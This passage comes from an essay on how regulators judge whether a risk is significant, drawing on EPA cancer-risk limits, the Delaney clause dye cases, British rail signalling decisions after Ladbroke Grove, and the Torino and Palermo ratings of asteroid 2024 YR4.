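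The EPA had estimated that 4.6 million people lived near uncontrolled plants and that the gas might cause up to 20 cancers among them each year. Over 70 years, that comes to an average risk of at most 1 in 3,300. The new equipment was to cut emissions by 95%, which would reduce the average risk to about 1 in 66,000. People living closest to the plants would face a higher risk. The EPA never explained whether either average risk was significant.

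The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, sued after the EPA dropped a plan for stricter limits. The group argued that if no level is known to be harmless, the law requires zero emissions. The EPA argued that it could base limits on what equipment could achieve. Bork (1987) rejected both positions in *Natural Resources Defense Council Inc v. US Environmental Protection Agency*, an opinion for the full federal appeals court in Washington.

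Suppose a pollutant is known to do harm at 100 ppm, and factories can feasibly get no lower than 99 ppm. At the hearing, the EPA's lawyer said that the agency could set the limit at 99 ppm if going lower would cost far too much for the benefit. This troubled Bork, who reasoned that on that reading the EPA never had to find that a level was safe.

Bork required the EPA to set limits in two steps. The agency first has to decide what is safe, considering only the risk to health, not cost or feasibility. Like the Supreme Court in the workplace benzene case, he said that "safe" need not mean "risk-free". The agency should use expert judgement to decide which risks are "acceptable in the world in which we live", and set the limit at zero if it finds none acceptable. In the second step it adds the ample margin of safety, and there it may consider uncertainty, cost and technology. Bork let the agency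 choose how to decide what is safe.

Bork's appeal to everyday life, which borrowed the Supreme Court's examples of driving a car and breathing city air, is hard to turn into a number. In 1977 the FDA put the average risk of dying in a motor accident at about 1 in 4,000 a year, which adds up to roughly 1 in 58 over 70 years. No agency would let a factory impose that risk on its neighbours. People accept the risk of driving partly because cars are useful and partly because they have some control over it. Bork's first step excludes the cost of reducing a risk, yet he explained it with risks that people accept in return for benefits.

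In 1989, the EPA adopted a two-step approach in a rule on benzene from industrial plants. It first estimates the added cancer risk for a person who breathes the highest concentration near a plant for 70 years. The agency presumes that a risk of up to about 1 in 10,000 is acceptable, but before deciding, it also weighs other health information, such as the expected number of cases in the whole population, the distribution of risk among people, other illnesses the pollutant causes and the uncertainty of the estimates. In the second step, it tries to bring as many people as possible below 1 in 1 million, taking cost and feasibility into account.

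Under this scheme, officials start from a risk of 1 in 10,000 and can move in either direction after weighing the other factors. Sadowitz and Graham describe it more rigidly, as protection for the most exposed person whatever the cost. They are right about cost, but the word "presume" lets the EPA accept a somewhat higher risk or reject a lower one on health grounds.

Congress came close to replacing the presumption with a firm limit. *Legislating Acceptable Cancer Risk from Exposure to Toxic Chemicals* (Rosenthal, Gray and Graham, 1992) recounts that the main clean air bills of 1989 would have written maximum risks into the law. Their supporters wanted to give officials less discretion. But the Clean Air Act Amendments of 1990 used a number only to trigger further review. Factories first have to install strong pollution controls, and if the most exposed person's remaining risk is above 1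 in 1 million, the EPA has to consider whether to require more.

The agency still uses the two steps of its 1989 rule in these reviews. In 2008 the appeals court in Washington agreed that the EPA need not bring every risk below 1 in 1 million. In 2024 the EPA judged that plants sterilising medical equipment with ethylene oxide posed an unacceptable risk, and tightened their limits. In July 2025 President Donald Trump exempted dozens of the plants from the new requirements for two years. He used a power that covers cases where the technology is unavailable and national security is at stake, considerations that the EPA must ignore when it decides what is safe.

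### Two dyes and a limit of zero

Congress can also forbid agencies from weighing the risk at all. In the 1980s the FDA tried to apply its 1 in 1 million standard to dyes, although the Delaney clause for dyes has no exception like the one for animal drugs. It approved Orange No. 17 and Red No. 19 for cosmetics, even though both had caused cancer in animals. The agency estimated the lifetime risk at 1 in 19 billion for the orange dye and 1 in 9 million for the red.

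If all 340 million people in the United States had the estimated exposure for a lifetime, the red dye would cause about 38 cases of cancer. The orange dye would probably cause none, since the expected number is about 0.02. The consumer group Public Citizen sued Frank Young, the head of the FDA, to overturn the approvals.

The FDA could cite a 1979 appeals court ruling that allowed it to ignore trivial risks unless Congress specifically provided otherwise, as Sadowitz and Graham report. In *Public Citizen v. Young* (1987), the same court held that Congress had done so for dyes. The judges did not dispute that the risks were trivial, but they concluded that the wording and history of the Delaney Clause barred the FDA from approving any dye it had found to cause cancer in animals.

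The clause still has this effect. In January 2025 the FDA withdrew its approval of Red No. 3 in food because the dye causes cancer in male rats, even as it said that the process behind those cancers does not occur in humans.

A ban of this kind is a fixed cutoff with the permitted probability set at zero. It is clear, and no manufacturer can weaken it by disputing an estimate. But it applies to any chemical that has produced tumours in a test, however small the risk. This led to odd results for pesticides. Officials could permit a small carcinogenic residue on a raw crop after weighing its benefits, but the Delaney clause banned the residue if it became concentrated in processed food. The EPA and the FDA tried to apply a limit of 1 in 1 million to both kinds of food, but another appeals court stopped them in 1992. Congress removed pesticide residues from the clause four years later.

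Congress's strict rule for dyes has some justification. People don't need orange lipstick the way they need cooked food or clean water, so the public loses little from a ban. But if that was why the rule was so strict, Congress considered the product's benefits when deciding how much risk was too much. Applying the same rule to every carcinogen would be much harder to defend.

### What agencies did in 132 decisions

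Although these laws differ greatly, Travis, Richter and colleagues (1987), in *Cancer risk management*, looked for a common pattern in how agencies acted. They collected 132 federal decisions about chemicals and radiation in which an agency had estimated the cancer risk before deciding whether to regulate. For each decision they recorded up to three figures: the lifetime risk of the most exposed person, the number of people exposed, and the expected number of cancer deaths a year in the whole population.

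They then plotted the most exposed person's risk against the expected deaths and drew two lines. Agencies had always acted to reduce risks above the upper line and had never acted on risks below the lower one. Both lines sloped downwards, so agencies tolerated less individual risk when they expected more deaths.

| Expected deaths in the population | Always acted above | Never acted below |
|---|---|---|
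| Very few | about 4 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Very many, with most of the country exposed | about 3 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 million |

Travis and colleagues compared 58 decisions affecting between 9,700 and 230 million people and found no strong correlation between the size of the exposed population and the likelihood of regulation. The expected number of deaths mattered instead. A chemical may reach millions of people in amounts that harm almost none of them, even if one person near a factory faces a substantial risk.

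The EPA declined to regulate natural radioactive emissions from phosphorus plants. It acknowledged that the risk to the most exposed people was relatively high and might have justified regulation if it had been the only criterion, but weighed that risk against the very small number of expected deaths and other factors, including cost.

Between the two lines, whether agencies acted depended mostly on cost. Among 23 chemicals with cost estimates, they regulated those in this middle region when regulation would cost less than $2 million per life saved, and did not when it would cost more. Above the upper line, they acted regardless of cost. Travis and colleagues proposed that agencies adopt this pattern as explicit guidelines, but recognised that no absolute rule was possible.

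This evidence counts against the idea that regulators use a single fixed cutoff. Regulators took no action on a risk of 1 in 10,000 when few deaths were expected, but the same risk was well inside the disputed region when many were expected. The outer lines fit a cutoff that depends on expected deaths, and a second cutoff, for cost, accounts for most of the cases between them. Kelly cites the study as support for one acceptable level of about 1 in 10,000, which overlooks the slope of the lines.

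The study has limits even as a description. It covers only hazards whose risk somebody had estimated, so it cannot show how agencies treated the ones they never examined. The estimates were also deliberately high. The figure for saccharin, an artificial sweetener, was 1,200 deaths a year, but the FDA's position was that the number lay between zero and 1,200. It was reasonable for Travis and colleagues to take such figures at face value, because officials had the same figures when they made their decisions. The thresholds therefore describe estimated risks, and the real risks may be much smaller. Nineteen of the cases in which few people faced high individual risks were workplace decisions, which the researchers included on the assumption that the public deserves at least as much protection as workers.

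Inferring what is acceptable from what agencies permitted is harder still. An agency may leave a risk unregulated because it lacks staff, an industry lobbied well, or a court might strike down a rule. The people who bear the risk may never have heard of it. Past decisions can help companies predict new ones and can reveal when an agency treats similar cases differently. They can also serve as a default that officials must justify departing from. But if the old decisions were too lax or too strict, following them would repeat the mistake.

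The pattern also depended on who was in office. Most of the decisions behind the two lines date from Ronald Reagan's presidency, and only six came before 1980. Until then, according to Travis and colleagues, officials had generally agreed that 1 in 1 million was the level of risk to ignore, however many people were exposed. Every decision below the lower line came after 1983. If the researchers had done the same study in 1979, they might have reported a limit 100 times as strict for risks that affect few people, with equal grounds for saying it represented what society accepts.

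## Rail crashes in Britain: does public concern make a risk significant?

On 5 October 1999, a commuter train passed a red signal at Ladbroke Grove in west London and hit a high-speed train, killing 31 people. Such crashes are rare. The philosopher Jonathan Wolff reports in *Risk, Fear, Blame, Shame and the Regulation of Public Safety* (2006) that rail accidents had killed about six passengers a year over the previous decade, while roads killed about 3,500 people a year. Yet Britain was willing to pay several times as much to prevent a death on the railways. If that was reasonable, the public's view of a risk can help to make it significant, even when its probability and the expected number of deaths are low.

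### The duty to keep reducing a risk

HSE oversaw rail safety at the time, using a framework it had first devised for nuclear power stations. Sir Frank Layfield, who led the public inquiry into the Sizewell B reactor, had recommended in 1986 that HSE publish tolerable levels of risk. He also said that public opinion should be the basis for evaluating risk.

HSE's yearly limits for the risk of death, 1 in 1,000 for workers and 1 in 10,000 for the public, mark the top of the tolerable range. Risks above them are normally unacceptable whatever the benefits, and risks below 1 in 1 million are broadly acceptable. Between these levels, society may tolerate a risk for its benefits, but whoever creates the risk has to reduce it as far as is "reasonably practicable".

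The courts explained the phrase "reasonably practicable" in *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), a case about a miner who died when the side of an underground roadway collapsed. As HSE summarises the ruling, an employer must compare the risk with the money, time and trouble needed to avert it. The employer may decline to take further measures only if it can show that these would be grossly disproportionate to the risk.

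In Wolff's example of the calculation, a factory has 1,000 machine operators, and machines of this type kill 1 in 10,000 of their operators each year. The factory should therefore expect one death every ten years. A modification would halve the risk and so prevent half a death over ten years. Britain at the time valued preventing a death at about £1 million, which makes the modification worth £500,000. The £1 million figure meant that an average person would pay about £10 to reduce their own risk of death by 1 in 100,000, not that any particular person's life had that price.

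Wolff says the employer must install the modification only if it costs less than £500,000, but this leaves out gross disproportion. A £600,000 modification would fail an even-handed comparison of cost and benefit, though the *Edwards* test would probably still require it. HSE sets no fixed ratio at which a cost becomes grossly disproportionate, and says the margin depends on the circumstances.

The upper limits decide few cases. In 1999/2000 the yearly risk of death was about 1 in 13,000 in farming, forestry and related work, and 1 in 21,000 in construction, both far below the limit for workers. HSE acknowledges that its limits "rarely bite" and that societal concerns often matter far more in deciding whether a risk is unacceptable.

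### Who may count public concern

HSE defines societal concerns as threats that could damage the institutions responsible for protecting people, such as Parliament or the government, if the harm occurred. Its typical examples are railways, nuclear power and genetic modification. Often, such hazards could kill many people at once, endanger vulnerable groups, or impose risks on some people while others get the benefits.

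The definition combines reasons of very different strength. An unfair distribution of risk is a reason to protect the people who bear it. A minister's fear of embarrassment is a much weaker reason, unless losing public trust would make people less safe. The public also may not share a single concern. A report for the regulator, HSE's *Taking account of societal concerns about risk*, describes society as diverse groups whose concerns commonly conflict.

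A company has less freedom than the regulator to consider these concerns. HSE (2025) tells companies to count only societal risk, the danger of many deaths in one event, when they compare the cost of a measure with its benefit. HSE considers the other concerns when it develops the rules. It cites Ladbroke Grove as an accident that caused societal concern, because it led to a public inquiry and damaged confidence in the industry and the regulator.

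This division of labour affected which safety systems the railway installed. A rail company could refuse to install equipment that was not reasonably practicable, but the government could still require it by regulation.

### The cost of stopping trains at red signals

In the 1990s, British trains had a warning system that sounded an alarm as the driver approached a red signal and applied the brakes if the driver did not respond. A driver could cancel the warning and carry on. British Rail tested a stronger system, Automatic Train Protection (ATP), which could take control and stop the train.

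In 1995 the government decided against fitting ATP across the network. The transport secretary told Parliament that the costs would "far outweigh the benefits" (Hansard, 1995). The accidents that ATP could prevent caused only about 3% of railway deaths and injuries, excluding trespassers and suicides. The trade magazine StrategicRISK put the cost at £11 million per life saved.

The railway adopted a cheaper system, the Train Protection and Warning System (TPWS), which Dyer describes in *The future for UK train protection systems*. Two radio loops on the track before a signal trigger the train's brakes if it covers the distance between them too quickly while the signal is red. Another pair at the signal brakes any train that passes it at red. The basic version could stop a train travelling at up to 74 mph within the standard 200 yards beyond a signal, if the train had good brakes, but about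 a third of the network allowed speeds above 75 mph. A joint inquiry led by Professor John Uff and Lord Cullen expected TPWS to cut the likelihood of deaths from trains passing red signals by about two-thirds.

Ministers made TPWS compulsory in the summer of 1999, a few months before Ladbroke Grove, so alarm at that crash cannot explain the original decision. A crash at Southall had killed seven people in 1997. After Ladbroke Grove, the track owner Railtrack promised to finish installing TPWS in 2003, a year before the legal deadline, and the joint inquiry recommended a newer European form of ATP for all trains running above 100 mph.

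The table compares the cost per death prevented with two official values. Road planners used £1 million. The rail industry used £3.46 million for accidents that could kill several people and for risks that were close to intolerable, according to Hansard (2002). The figures come from different years, so the ratios are approximate.

| System | Cost per death prevented | Ratio to the road value | Ratio to the rail value |
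|---|---|---|---|
| British Rail's ATP | £11 million | 11 | 3 |
| TPWS | £5 million to £20 million | 5 to 20 | 1.4 to 6 |
| Newer ATP | nearly £100 million | nearly 100 | nearly 29 |

For TPWS, the conclusion depends heavily on which value is right. At the lower estimate, its cost is only 1.4 times the rail value, which an employer could hardly call grossly disproportionate. But the higher rail value already gives extra weight to deaths that happen together, so using it to justify TPWS assumes part of what critics dispute. The newer ATP looks like poor value for safety on either figure.

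Wolff's £100 million figure compares the whole cost of the newer system with the passenger lives it would save. He notes that most supporters of the system based their case on its commercial benefits and better train performance. In 2003 a minister cited estimates of £3.7 billion in costs over 40 years and £7.5 billion in total benefits (Hansard 2003). If those estimates were right, the system would have been worth buying even if it saved no lives. The estimates deserve caution, because HSE's *Train Protection*, a review of the project's economics, found many weaknesses in the programme team's analysis. The review also advised against the joint inquiry's timetable, so public concern did not settle the matter.

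### Why the cause of a death might matter

Somebody may die in a house fire because a rodent gnawed through a wire, an electrician worked carelessly or an arsonist set the house alight. Wolff argues that people may want to eliminate some of these causes before others, even if the harm and its probability are the same. A government could spend its fire safety budget wherever it would prevent the most deaths, or it could give priority to catching arsonists. Wolff doubts that valuing each life saved at £1 million could justify the resources spent on stopping murderers and terrorists.

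Wolff thinks the cause of a hazard matters because of the fear, blame and shame it produces. He compares two derailments that kill the same number of people. Poor track maintenance causes the first. The second happens when a car bursts a tyre and skids through a fence into the path of a train. The public would blame the railway far more for the first. People may also feel ashamed to live in a rich country where a train's safety depends on its driver responding correctly to a light and a bell.

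Wolff accepts that education would be a better remedy for fear if it worked. But he considers information campaigns expensive and rarely more than slightly effective, so paying for a nearly useless safety device might be the cheapest way to calm people.

He does not claim that governments should act on these feelings. He argues that spending which prevents few deaths is irrational only if its sole purpose is to prevent deaths. He also says such spending persists because a rail company cannot transfer what it saves on safety to the roads, and because no company wants the next crash to happen on its own line.

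The obvious objection is that other people die when the money is spent on rail. TPWS cost about £585 million, so at £5 million to £20 million per death prevented, it would prevent 29 to 117 deaths. On the roads, at £1 million per death prevented, the same money would prevent 585. Wolff's point about companies does not answer this objection, because taxpayers were going to provide much of the money. Dyer reports that the inquiry left the choice between rail safety and road safety to the government, which could have chosen roads.

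A defender of the spending would therefore have to say how much the reduction in fear, blame and shame was worth. Britain had about 58 million people, so TPWS cost about £10 per person. Preventing 29 to 117 deaths reduces the average person's risk by between 1 in 2 million and 1 in 500,000. If a reduction of 1 in 100,000 is worth £10, this is worth between 50p and £2. To justify the spending, the other benefits would have to be worth at least £8 per person.

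People might be willing to pay £8 to worry less about trains, but a government should ask them before assuming so, and tell them what else the money could do. Blame adds less than fear to the case for a new braking system, because blame is a reason to hold a negligent company to account, and a court can do that without the public buying the system.

### Risks people choose

Consent is another possible reason for treating rail and road differently. In *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969), the American engineer Chauncey Starr compared the deaths per hour of exposure from various activities with estimates of their benefits. He concluded that, for similar benefits, the public accepted risks about 1,000 times as great from voluntary activities, such as skiing and smoking, as from involuntary ones, such as electric power.

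HSE's tenfold difference between workers and the public makes a far smaller allowance for consent than Starr's figure. But Starr's figure is a poor guide to what the ratio should be, because he inferred what people found acceptable from risks they already lived with. Inferring it from past decisions by American agencies has the same weakness. Voluntary risks tend to differ from imposed ones in ways other than consent. HSE cites later psychological research in which people's attitudes also depended on how well they understood the hazard, how fairly the danger was shared and how far they could control their exposure.

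Rail passengers choose to travel, but they cannot influence the driving. A motorist has some control, which may explain why people demand more protection on trains. Control cannot explain the whole difference, because about 1,500 of the 3,500 people killed on British roads each year were not in cars. Many were pedestrians and cyclists, who had no control over the vehicles that hit them.

The moral case for distinguishing chosen from imposed risks does not depend on public attention. A factory that exposes its neighbours to a chemical imposes a risk on them even if nobody notices. A regulator can therefore take consent into account without measuring how alarmed people are.

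### When attention misleads

Salience can distort people's judgements of how likely a harm is. Evans (2013), in *The economics of railway safety*, notes that collisions and derailments get most of the attention but account for a small minority of railway deaths. Wolff describes an unpublished survey in which about 1,000 people guessed how many rail passengers died in accidents each year. Leaving out extreme guesses, the average answer was 99, more than 16 times the true figure.

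Correct figures could fix a mistaken guess about a probability, but people may also give too little weight to a probability they know. Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee tested this in *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks* (2001). They asked people to imagine either a 1% or a 99% chance of a bad outcome and to say what they would pay to avoid it. The outcome was either a loss of $20 or a brief, painful but harmless electric shock. The table gives the median answers.

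| Outcome to avoid | 1% chance | 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Losing $20 | $1 | $18 |
| Electric shock | $7 | $10 |

When the probability rose 99-fold, people would pay 18 times as much to avoid losing money, but less than one and a half times as much to avoid the shock. Rottenstreich and Hsee concluded that people are less sensitive to probability when an outcome arouses strong feelings. A. Peter McGraw, Eldar Shafir and Alexander Todorov offered a different explanation in 2010. They argued that multiplying $20 by 1% is easy, while a shock has no obvious number to multiply.

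On either explanation, the amount people would pay to avoid a train crash may depend heavily on how terrible they think it would be and very little on how likely it is. A regulator who relied on public demand could pay nearly as much to remove a 1 in 1 million risk as a 1 in 10,000 risk. This is a good reason to have experts estimate the probability separately, even if the public helps judge how bad the outcome would be. The experiment involved small, imaginary stakes, so it cannot show how large the error would be for railways.

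Fear may also lead people to choose a more dangerous alternative. The German psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer estimated in 2004 that 353 more Americans than usual died on the roads in the last three months of 2001 because people avoided flying after the September 11 attacks. That was more than died aboard the four hijacked planes. In 2006 he extended the estimate to about 1,500 deaths over a year.

Researchers disagree about the size and cause of the increase in road deaths. Garrick Blalock and colleagues (2009) allowed for weather and other trends and estimated a higher figure of about 327 extra deaths a month in late 2001. Jenny Su and colleagues (2009) found that the rise was greatest in the Northeast, where more drivers also received citations involving alcohol or drugs. They suggested that stress had made people drive worse. Alejandro López-Rousseau (2005) found that Spaniards took fewer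 trains after the 2004 Madrid bombings but found no matching rise in road deaths.

If Su and colleagues are right, fear caused some of the deaths without leading people to make a bad choice between planes and cars. People who did switch from flying to driving may also have had a sensible reason at first, since nobody knew in September 2001 whether more hijackings would follow.

### What a crash can reveal

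An accident can rightly make people more worried if it reveals a fault that may exist elsewhere. Suppose engineers think there is a 1% chance that a hidden defect affects track across the network. With the defect, the chance of a serious derailment in a given year is 50%, and without it the chance is 2%. If a train then derails, the probability that the defect exists becomes:

(0.01 × 0.5) / (0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.02) ≈ 0.20

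After a single crash, the chance of a derailment in the following year rises from about 2.5% to about 12%, so people who become more alarmed are responding correctly to new evidence.

Wolff suggests that people react more strongly to a derailment caused by poor maintenance than to one caused by a burst tyre on a passing car because they blame the railway for the first. But passengers may also think the remaining risk is higher after the first, since poor maintenance in one place makes faults elsewhere more likely, while a burst tyre is evidence of almost nothing about the track. A fairer test of whether blame matters by itself would compare reactions to the two accidents after engineers had inspected the whole network and found no other faults.

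The crashes of the 1990s revealed such faults. The train in the Southall crash was running with its warning system switched off, and Dyer reports that the inquiry found this was not uncommon. The operator's warning equipment had been developing almost ten faults a week. At Ladbroke Grove, Railway Gazette reports, eight other drivers had passed the same signal at red since 1993. The industry had reason to know about the danger, so the public mainly learned from the crash that the people in charge had not dealt with it.

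New evidence of a fault does not justify every precaution. Moving a badly placed signal, for example, may be a better response than fitting new equipment to every train. A decision can be sensible on the evidence available and still have a terrible result. StrategicRISK says ATP would have prevented the Ladbroke Grove crash, but Lord Cullen concluded that the train company's decision in 1998 not to fit it had been "reasonable".

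The aftermath of another crash, at Hatfield in October 2000, shows how caution can go too far. A rail shattered under a high-speed train and four people died. The industry slowed trains across the network while it checked for similar faults, and the disruption was so severe that many passengers drove instead. Wolff cites an estimate of as many as five extra road deaths in the first month, though he notes that the estimate was unsourced.

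The fault at Hatfield was a good reason to inspect the track. But on the invented figures above, a 12% yearly chance of another crash that kills four people amounts to about half an expected death a year. Speed restrictions that led to five deaths in a month would do more harm than good unless the hidden defect was much more dangerous than in the example.

Inspections also limit how long an accident can justify alarm, because the estimated risk should fall again if engineers find no more faults. Unlike a second derailment, further news coverage of the first is not new evidence. Any fear that remains is no longer a sign that the trains are dangerous, though it is still unpleasant and may be worth some money to relieve.

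TPWS also changed the estimated risk. The trade magazine RAIL later reported that no train passing a red signal had caused a death since the system's introduction in 2003. It cited a model that put the remaining risk of collisions at 0.55 deaths a year. Preventing all 22 deaths expected over 40 years would be worth about £76 million, using the rail industry's own value for preventing a death. The newer ATP would have cost £3.7 billion over the same period. It could also prevent some other accidents, such as those caused by speeding, but most of the justification for it would have to come from running a better railway or from how much people would pay for reassurance.

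## Asteroid 2024 YR4: measuring a risk against its background

In February 2025, NASA estimated that the asteroid 2024 YR4, now known to be about 60 metres across, had a 3.1% chance of hitting Earth on 22 December 2032. Public concern about an asteroid is as hard to measure as concern about trains, but astronomers have a formula for the background risk, which is another part of the context. By that formula, even when its estimated chance of impact was highest, 2024 YR4 was slightly less likely to hit Earth than another object with at least as much energy was to hit by that date. Observatories around the world still treated it as the most serious impact threat in almost two decades.

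### Two months of changing estimates

A telescope in Chile discovered 2024 YR4 on 27 December 2024, two days after its closest approach to Earth. *Astrometric follow-up of near-Earth asteroid 2024 YR4* (Micheli, Devogèle and colleagues, 2026) reports that monitoring centres identified a possible impact in 2032 right after the discovery was announced. The chance was then about 1 in 1,000. A month later it passed 1%, the level at which the International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN), a group of observatories and space agencies, notifies the United Nations.

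The network issued its first such notice on 29 January. IAWN's *Potential for Impact of Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4 on 22 December 2032* (2025) put the chance at 1.3% and described a corridor of possible impact sites that crossed northern South America and Africa. The network then agreed to send another notice if the chance rose above 10%, the threshold for planning on the ground, or fell below 1% (IAWN, 2025).

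The table shows some of NASA's estimates, with the asteroid's ratings on two scales that astronomers use to rank such threats.

| Date | Chance of hitting Earth | Torino scale | Palermo scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 December 2024 | 0.096% | 1 | −1.73 |
| 24 January 2025 | 0.91% | 1 | −0.69 |
| 27 January | 1.2% | 3 | −0.57 |
| 18 February | 3.1% | 3 | −0.18 |
| 20 February | 0.27% | 1 | −1.23 |
| 23 February | 0.004% | 0 | −3.08 |

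NASA's estimate of the chance of impact peaked at 3.1%, the highest it had ever recorded for an object of this size or larger (*Dark Skies Bring New Observations of Asteroid 2024 YR4, Lower Impact Probability*). The European Space Agency (ESA) calculated 2.8% on the same day. The chance rose because Earth took up a growing share of the shrinking range of the asteroid's possible positions (ESA, 2025).

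Suppose astronomers know only that an asteroid will cross a line 1.3 million km long, with every point equally likely. Earth is about 13,000 km wide, so the chance of a hit is 1%. If new observations narrow the range to 430,000 km and Earth is still inside it, the chance rises to 3%. But the new range has only about a one in three chance of including Earth, and otherwise the risk drops to zero. Nobody could have known in January that the estimate would rise, because an estimate certain to reach 3% should already have been 3%.

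Moonlight interrupted the observations for a week in February, and by then the asteroid was too faint for most telescopes. Astronomers used some of the world's largest, including the Very Large Telescope in Chile, to make the measurements that ruled out an impact. On 24 February, IAWN (2025) reported a 1 in 26,000 chance of impact and gave the all-clear.

The all-clear does not show that the warning was a mistake. If the estimates are accurate, about 99 of every 100 asteroids that reach a 1% chance of impact will miss. A notice and some telescope time are a small burden compared with the damage from an impact, so 99 false alarms for each real one may be acceptable. The same ratio would be hard to defend for evacuating a city, which is a reason to set a higher threshold for preparations on the ground.

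### A scale for the public

The Torino scale runs from 0 (virtually no risk) to 10 (certain global catastrophe), and each level covers a band of probabilities and impact energies. Astronomers introduced the scale in 1999 and toned it down in 2005, hoping to inform people without alarming them needlessly (Adler, 2005, *Impact risk scale revised*).

For an asteroid the size of 2024 YR4, an impact probability above 1% means level 3 on the Torino scale. Between 24 and 27 January the estimated probability rose by about a third, from 0.91% to 1.2%, and the rating jumped from 1 to 3. In *Quantifying the Risk Posed by Potential Earth Impacts*, Chesley, Chodas and colleagues (2002) had criticised the scale for this kind of jump, since two almost identical threats can fall on opposite sides of a boundary, and for giving the same rating whether the impact is 90 days or 90 years away. They thought these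 simplifications suited the public, but that specialists needed a finer measure to decide how much time to spend observing each object.

### A scale for specialists

Chesley and colleagues proposed the Palermo scale, which compares a possible impact with the background. If *P* is the probability of the impact, *f* is the yearly frequency of impacts with at least the same energy, and *T* is the number of years until the date, then the rating is:

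PS = log₁₀(*P* / (*f* × *T*))

A rating of 0 means that the impact is as likely as a background impact of at least that energy before the same date. A rating of −1 means that it is a tenth as likely, and +1 means ten times as likely. To estimate the background frequency, Chesley and colleagues used a simple formula, in which *E* is the energy in megatons of TNT:

*f* = 0.03 × *E*^(−0.8)

At the peak of the alarm, the estimated energy of 2024 YR4 was about 7.8 megatons and the possible impact was about 7.9 years away:

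*f* = 0.03 × 7.8^(−0.8) ≈ 0.0058 a year, or one impact every 170 years

*f* × *T* = 0.0058 × 7.9 ≈ 0.046

PS = log₁₀(0.031 / 0.046) ≈ −0.17

NASA's published maximum was −0.18, and the small difference is due to rounding. The asteroid was therefore about two-thirds as likely to hit Earth as a background object of at least the same energy.

Unlike the Torino rating, this result depends heavily on how soon the impact would happen. With the same energy and a 3.1% chance, the asteroid would have scored about +1.3 if the impact had been 90 days away and −1.2 if it had been 90 years away.

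It also depends on the asteroid's size, which was uncertain in February 2025. Astronomers estimated its size from its brightness, and a small, shiny asteroid can look as bright as a large, dark one. NASA's calculation assumed a diameter of 55 metres, but the plausible range was 40 to 90 metres. The next table assumes the same density and speed throughout, so energy is proportional to the cube of the diameter.

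| Diameter | Energy | Background chance before the date | Palermo rating at *P* = 3.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 m | 3 megatons | 9.8% | −0.50 |
| 55 m | 7.8 megatons | 4.6% | −0.17 |
| 60 m | 10 megatons | 3.7% | −0.08 |
| 90 m | 34 megatons | 1.4% | +0.34 |

These figures probably exaggerate the uncertainty. Chesley and colleagues note that dark asteroids tend to be less dense, so brightness alone usually gives the mass to within a factor of about two. But doubling the energy in NASA's calculation would have put the asteroid slightly above the background, so nobody could be sure at the time that it was below. *Thermophysical characterization of the potentially hazardous near-Earth object 2024 YR4* (Farnocchia, 2026) gives a diameter of 60.8 metres based on observations by the James Webb Space Telescope, so the 60-metre row is closest to the truth.

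Apophis, an asteroid about 375 metres across, shows how much size can matter. In 2004 it briefly had an estimated 2.7% chance of hitting Earth about 25 years later. If it had the same density and speed as 2024 YR4, it would release about 300 times as much energy. Impacts of that energy are so rare that Apophis's estimated chance of hitting Earth was well over ten times the background chance. Ranking the two asteroids by probability alone would have put 2024 YR4 above Apophis.

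### Why a risk below the background deserved attention

Chesley and colleagues thought that ratings above 0 should come to public attention and perhaps cause concern, but they also expected moderate public interest in anything above −2. They therefore did not treat 0 as the point where a threat begins to matter. By the −2 threshold, 2024 YR4 was worth some attention within days of its discovery.

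A threat with a date and a possible location is also easier to act on than the background. Most objects in the background estimate have no known date or target, so nobody can evacuate the right place or send a spacecraft to deflect them. With 2024 YR4, astronomers could find out within weeks whether there was anything to prepare for. They had to hurry, because the asteroid was fading and telescopes on the ground would soon be unable to see it until 2028. If the chance of impact had still been 3% when they lost sight of it, governments would have had to decide whether to start building a spacecraft before they knew if they needed one.

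If a significant risk is one serious enough to call for action, its significance depends partly on the actions available. It takes a much larger risk to justify an evacuation than to justify a few nights of telescope time. A supporter of a fixed cutoff could object that this confuses the size of a risk with the cost of reducing it, which the EPA separates by first deciding what is safe and considering cost only afterwards. That objection works if significance means only that a risk is large.

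The average for the whole planet also hid large differences between people. Suppose the corridor of possible impact sites was 20,000 km long, about half the distance around the world, and every point on it was equally likely. An asteroid of this size could do damage up to 50 km away, so a town on the line would be at risk from impacts along 100 km of it:

0.031 × 100 / 20,000 ≈ 1 in 6,500

A background impact could happen anywhere on Earth's 510 million square kilometres. The area within 50 km of the town is about 7,900 square kilometres:

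0.046 × 7,900 / 510,000,000 ≈ 1 in 1.4 million

The risk to that town from 2024 YR4 was therefore about 200 times the background, while a town far from the corridor faced no added risk. The statement that the asteroid's risk was slightly below background was useless to residents of either town.

### The chance of hitting the Moon

After astronomers ruled out an impact on Earth, the asteroid still had a small chance of hitting the Moon on the date of the possible Earth impact. *New data shows asteroid 2024 YR4 will narrowly miss the moon* (Strickland, 2026) reports that this chance had risen to 4.3% by June 2025. A lunar impact would have posed no significant physical danger to people on Earth, but *The Potential Danger to Satellites due to Ejecta* (Wiegert, Brown and colleagues, 2025) calculated that it could throw up to 100,000 tonnes of rock into space. The paper estimated a chance of about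 1% that the asteroid would hit a part of the Moon from which more than a tenth of this debris would reach Earth within days. Satellites might then receive years' worth of small impacts in a short time.

Neither scale covers this danger, because both rate impacts on Earth, but the Palermo formula can be adapted by using the background rate of impacts on the Moon. The Moon's target area is about a thirteenth of Earth's, so impacts of 6.5 megatons, the energy that Wiegert and colleagues estimated, should happen there about once every 2,000 years. A 4.3% chance of impact within seven and a half years is more than ten times the background chance over the same period, which gives a rating of about +1.

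The lunar impact would therefore have rated far higher than the impact on Earth did, even though it threatened satellites and astronauts instead of cities. Comparing a risk with the background measures how unusual the event would be. This is a good guide to how serious the event is only when the hazards being compared do similar harm.

Most astronomers expected to wait until 2028 to learn whether the asteroid would hit the Moon in 2032. But de Wit, Rivkin and colleagues (2026), in *JWST Observations of Asteroid 2024 YR4 Rule Out a 2032 Lunar Impact*, found two brief opportunities to observe it with the Webb telescope in February 2026. The asteroid was the faintest near-Earth object anyone had detected. The new observations cut the uncertainty about the 2032 encounter by a factor of more than 30 and showed that the asteroid should pass 22,900 km from the Moon's centre, give or take 800 km.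 They also ruled out any impact on Earth for the next century.

Deen and Lam (2026), in *2024 YR4*, reached a similar result by searching old survey images. They found what may be the asteroid in images from 2016. If it is, the distance would be about 22,000 km. The identification still needs confirmation, but the Webb result does not depend on it.

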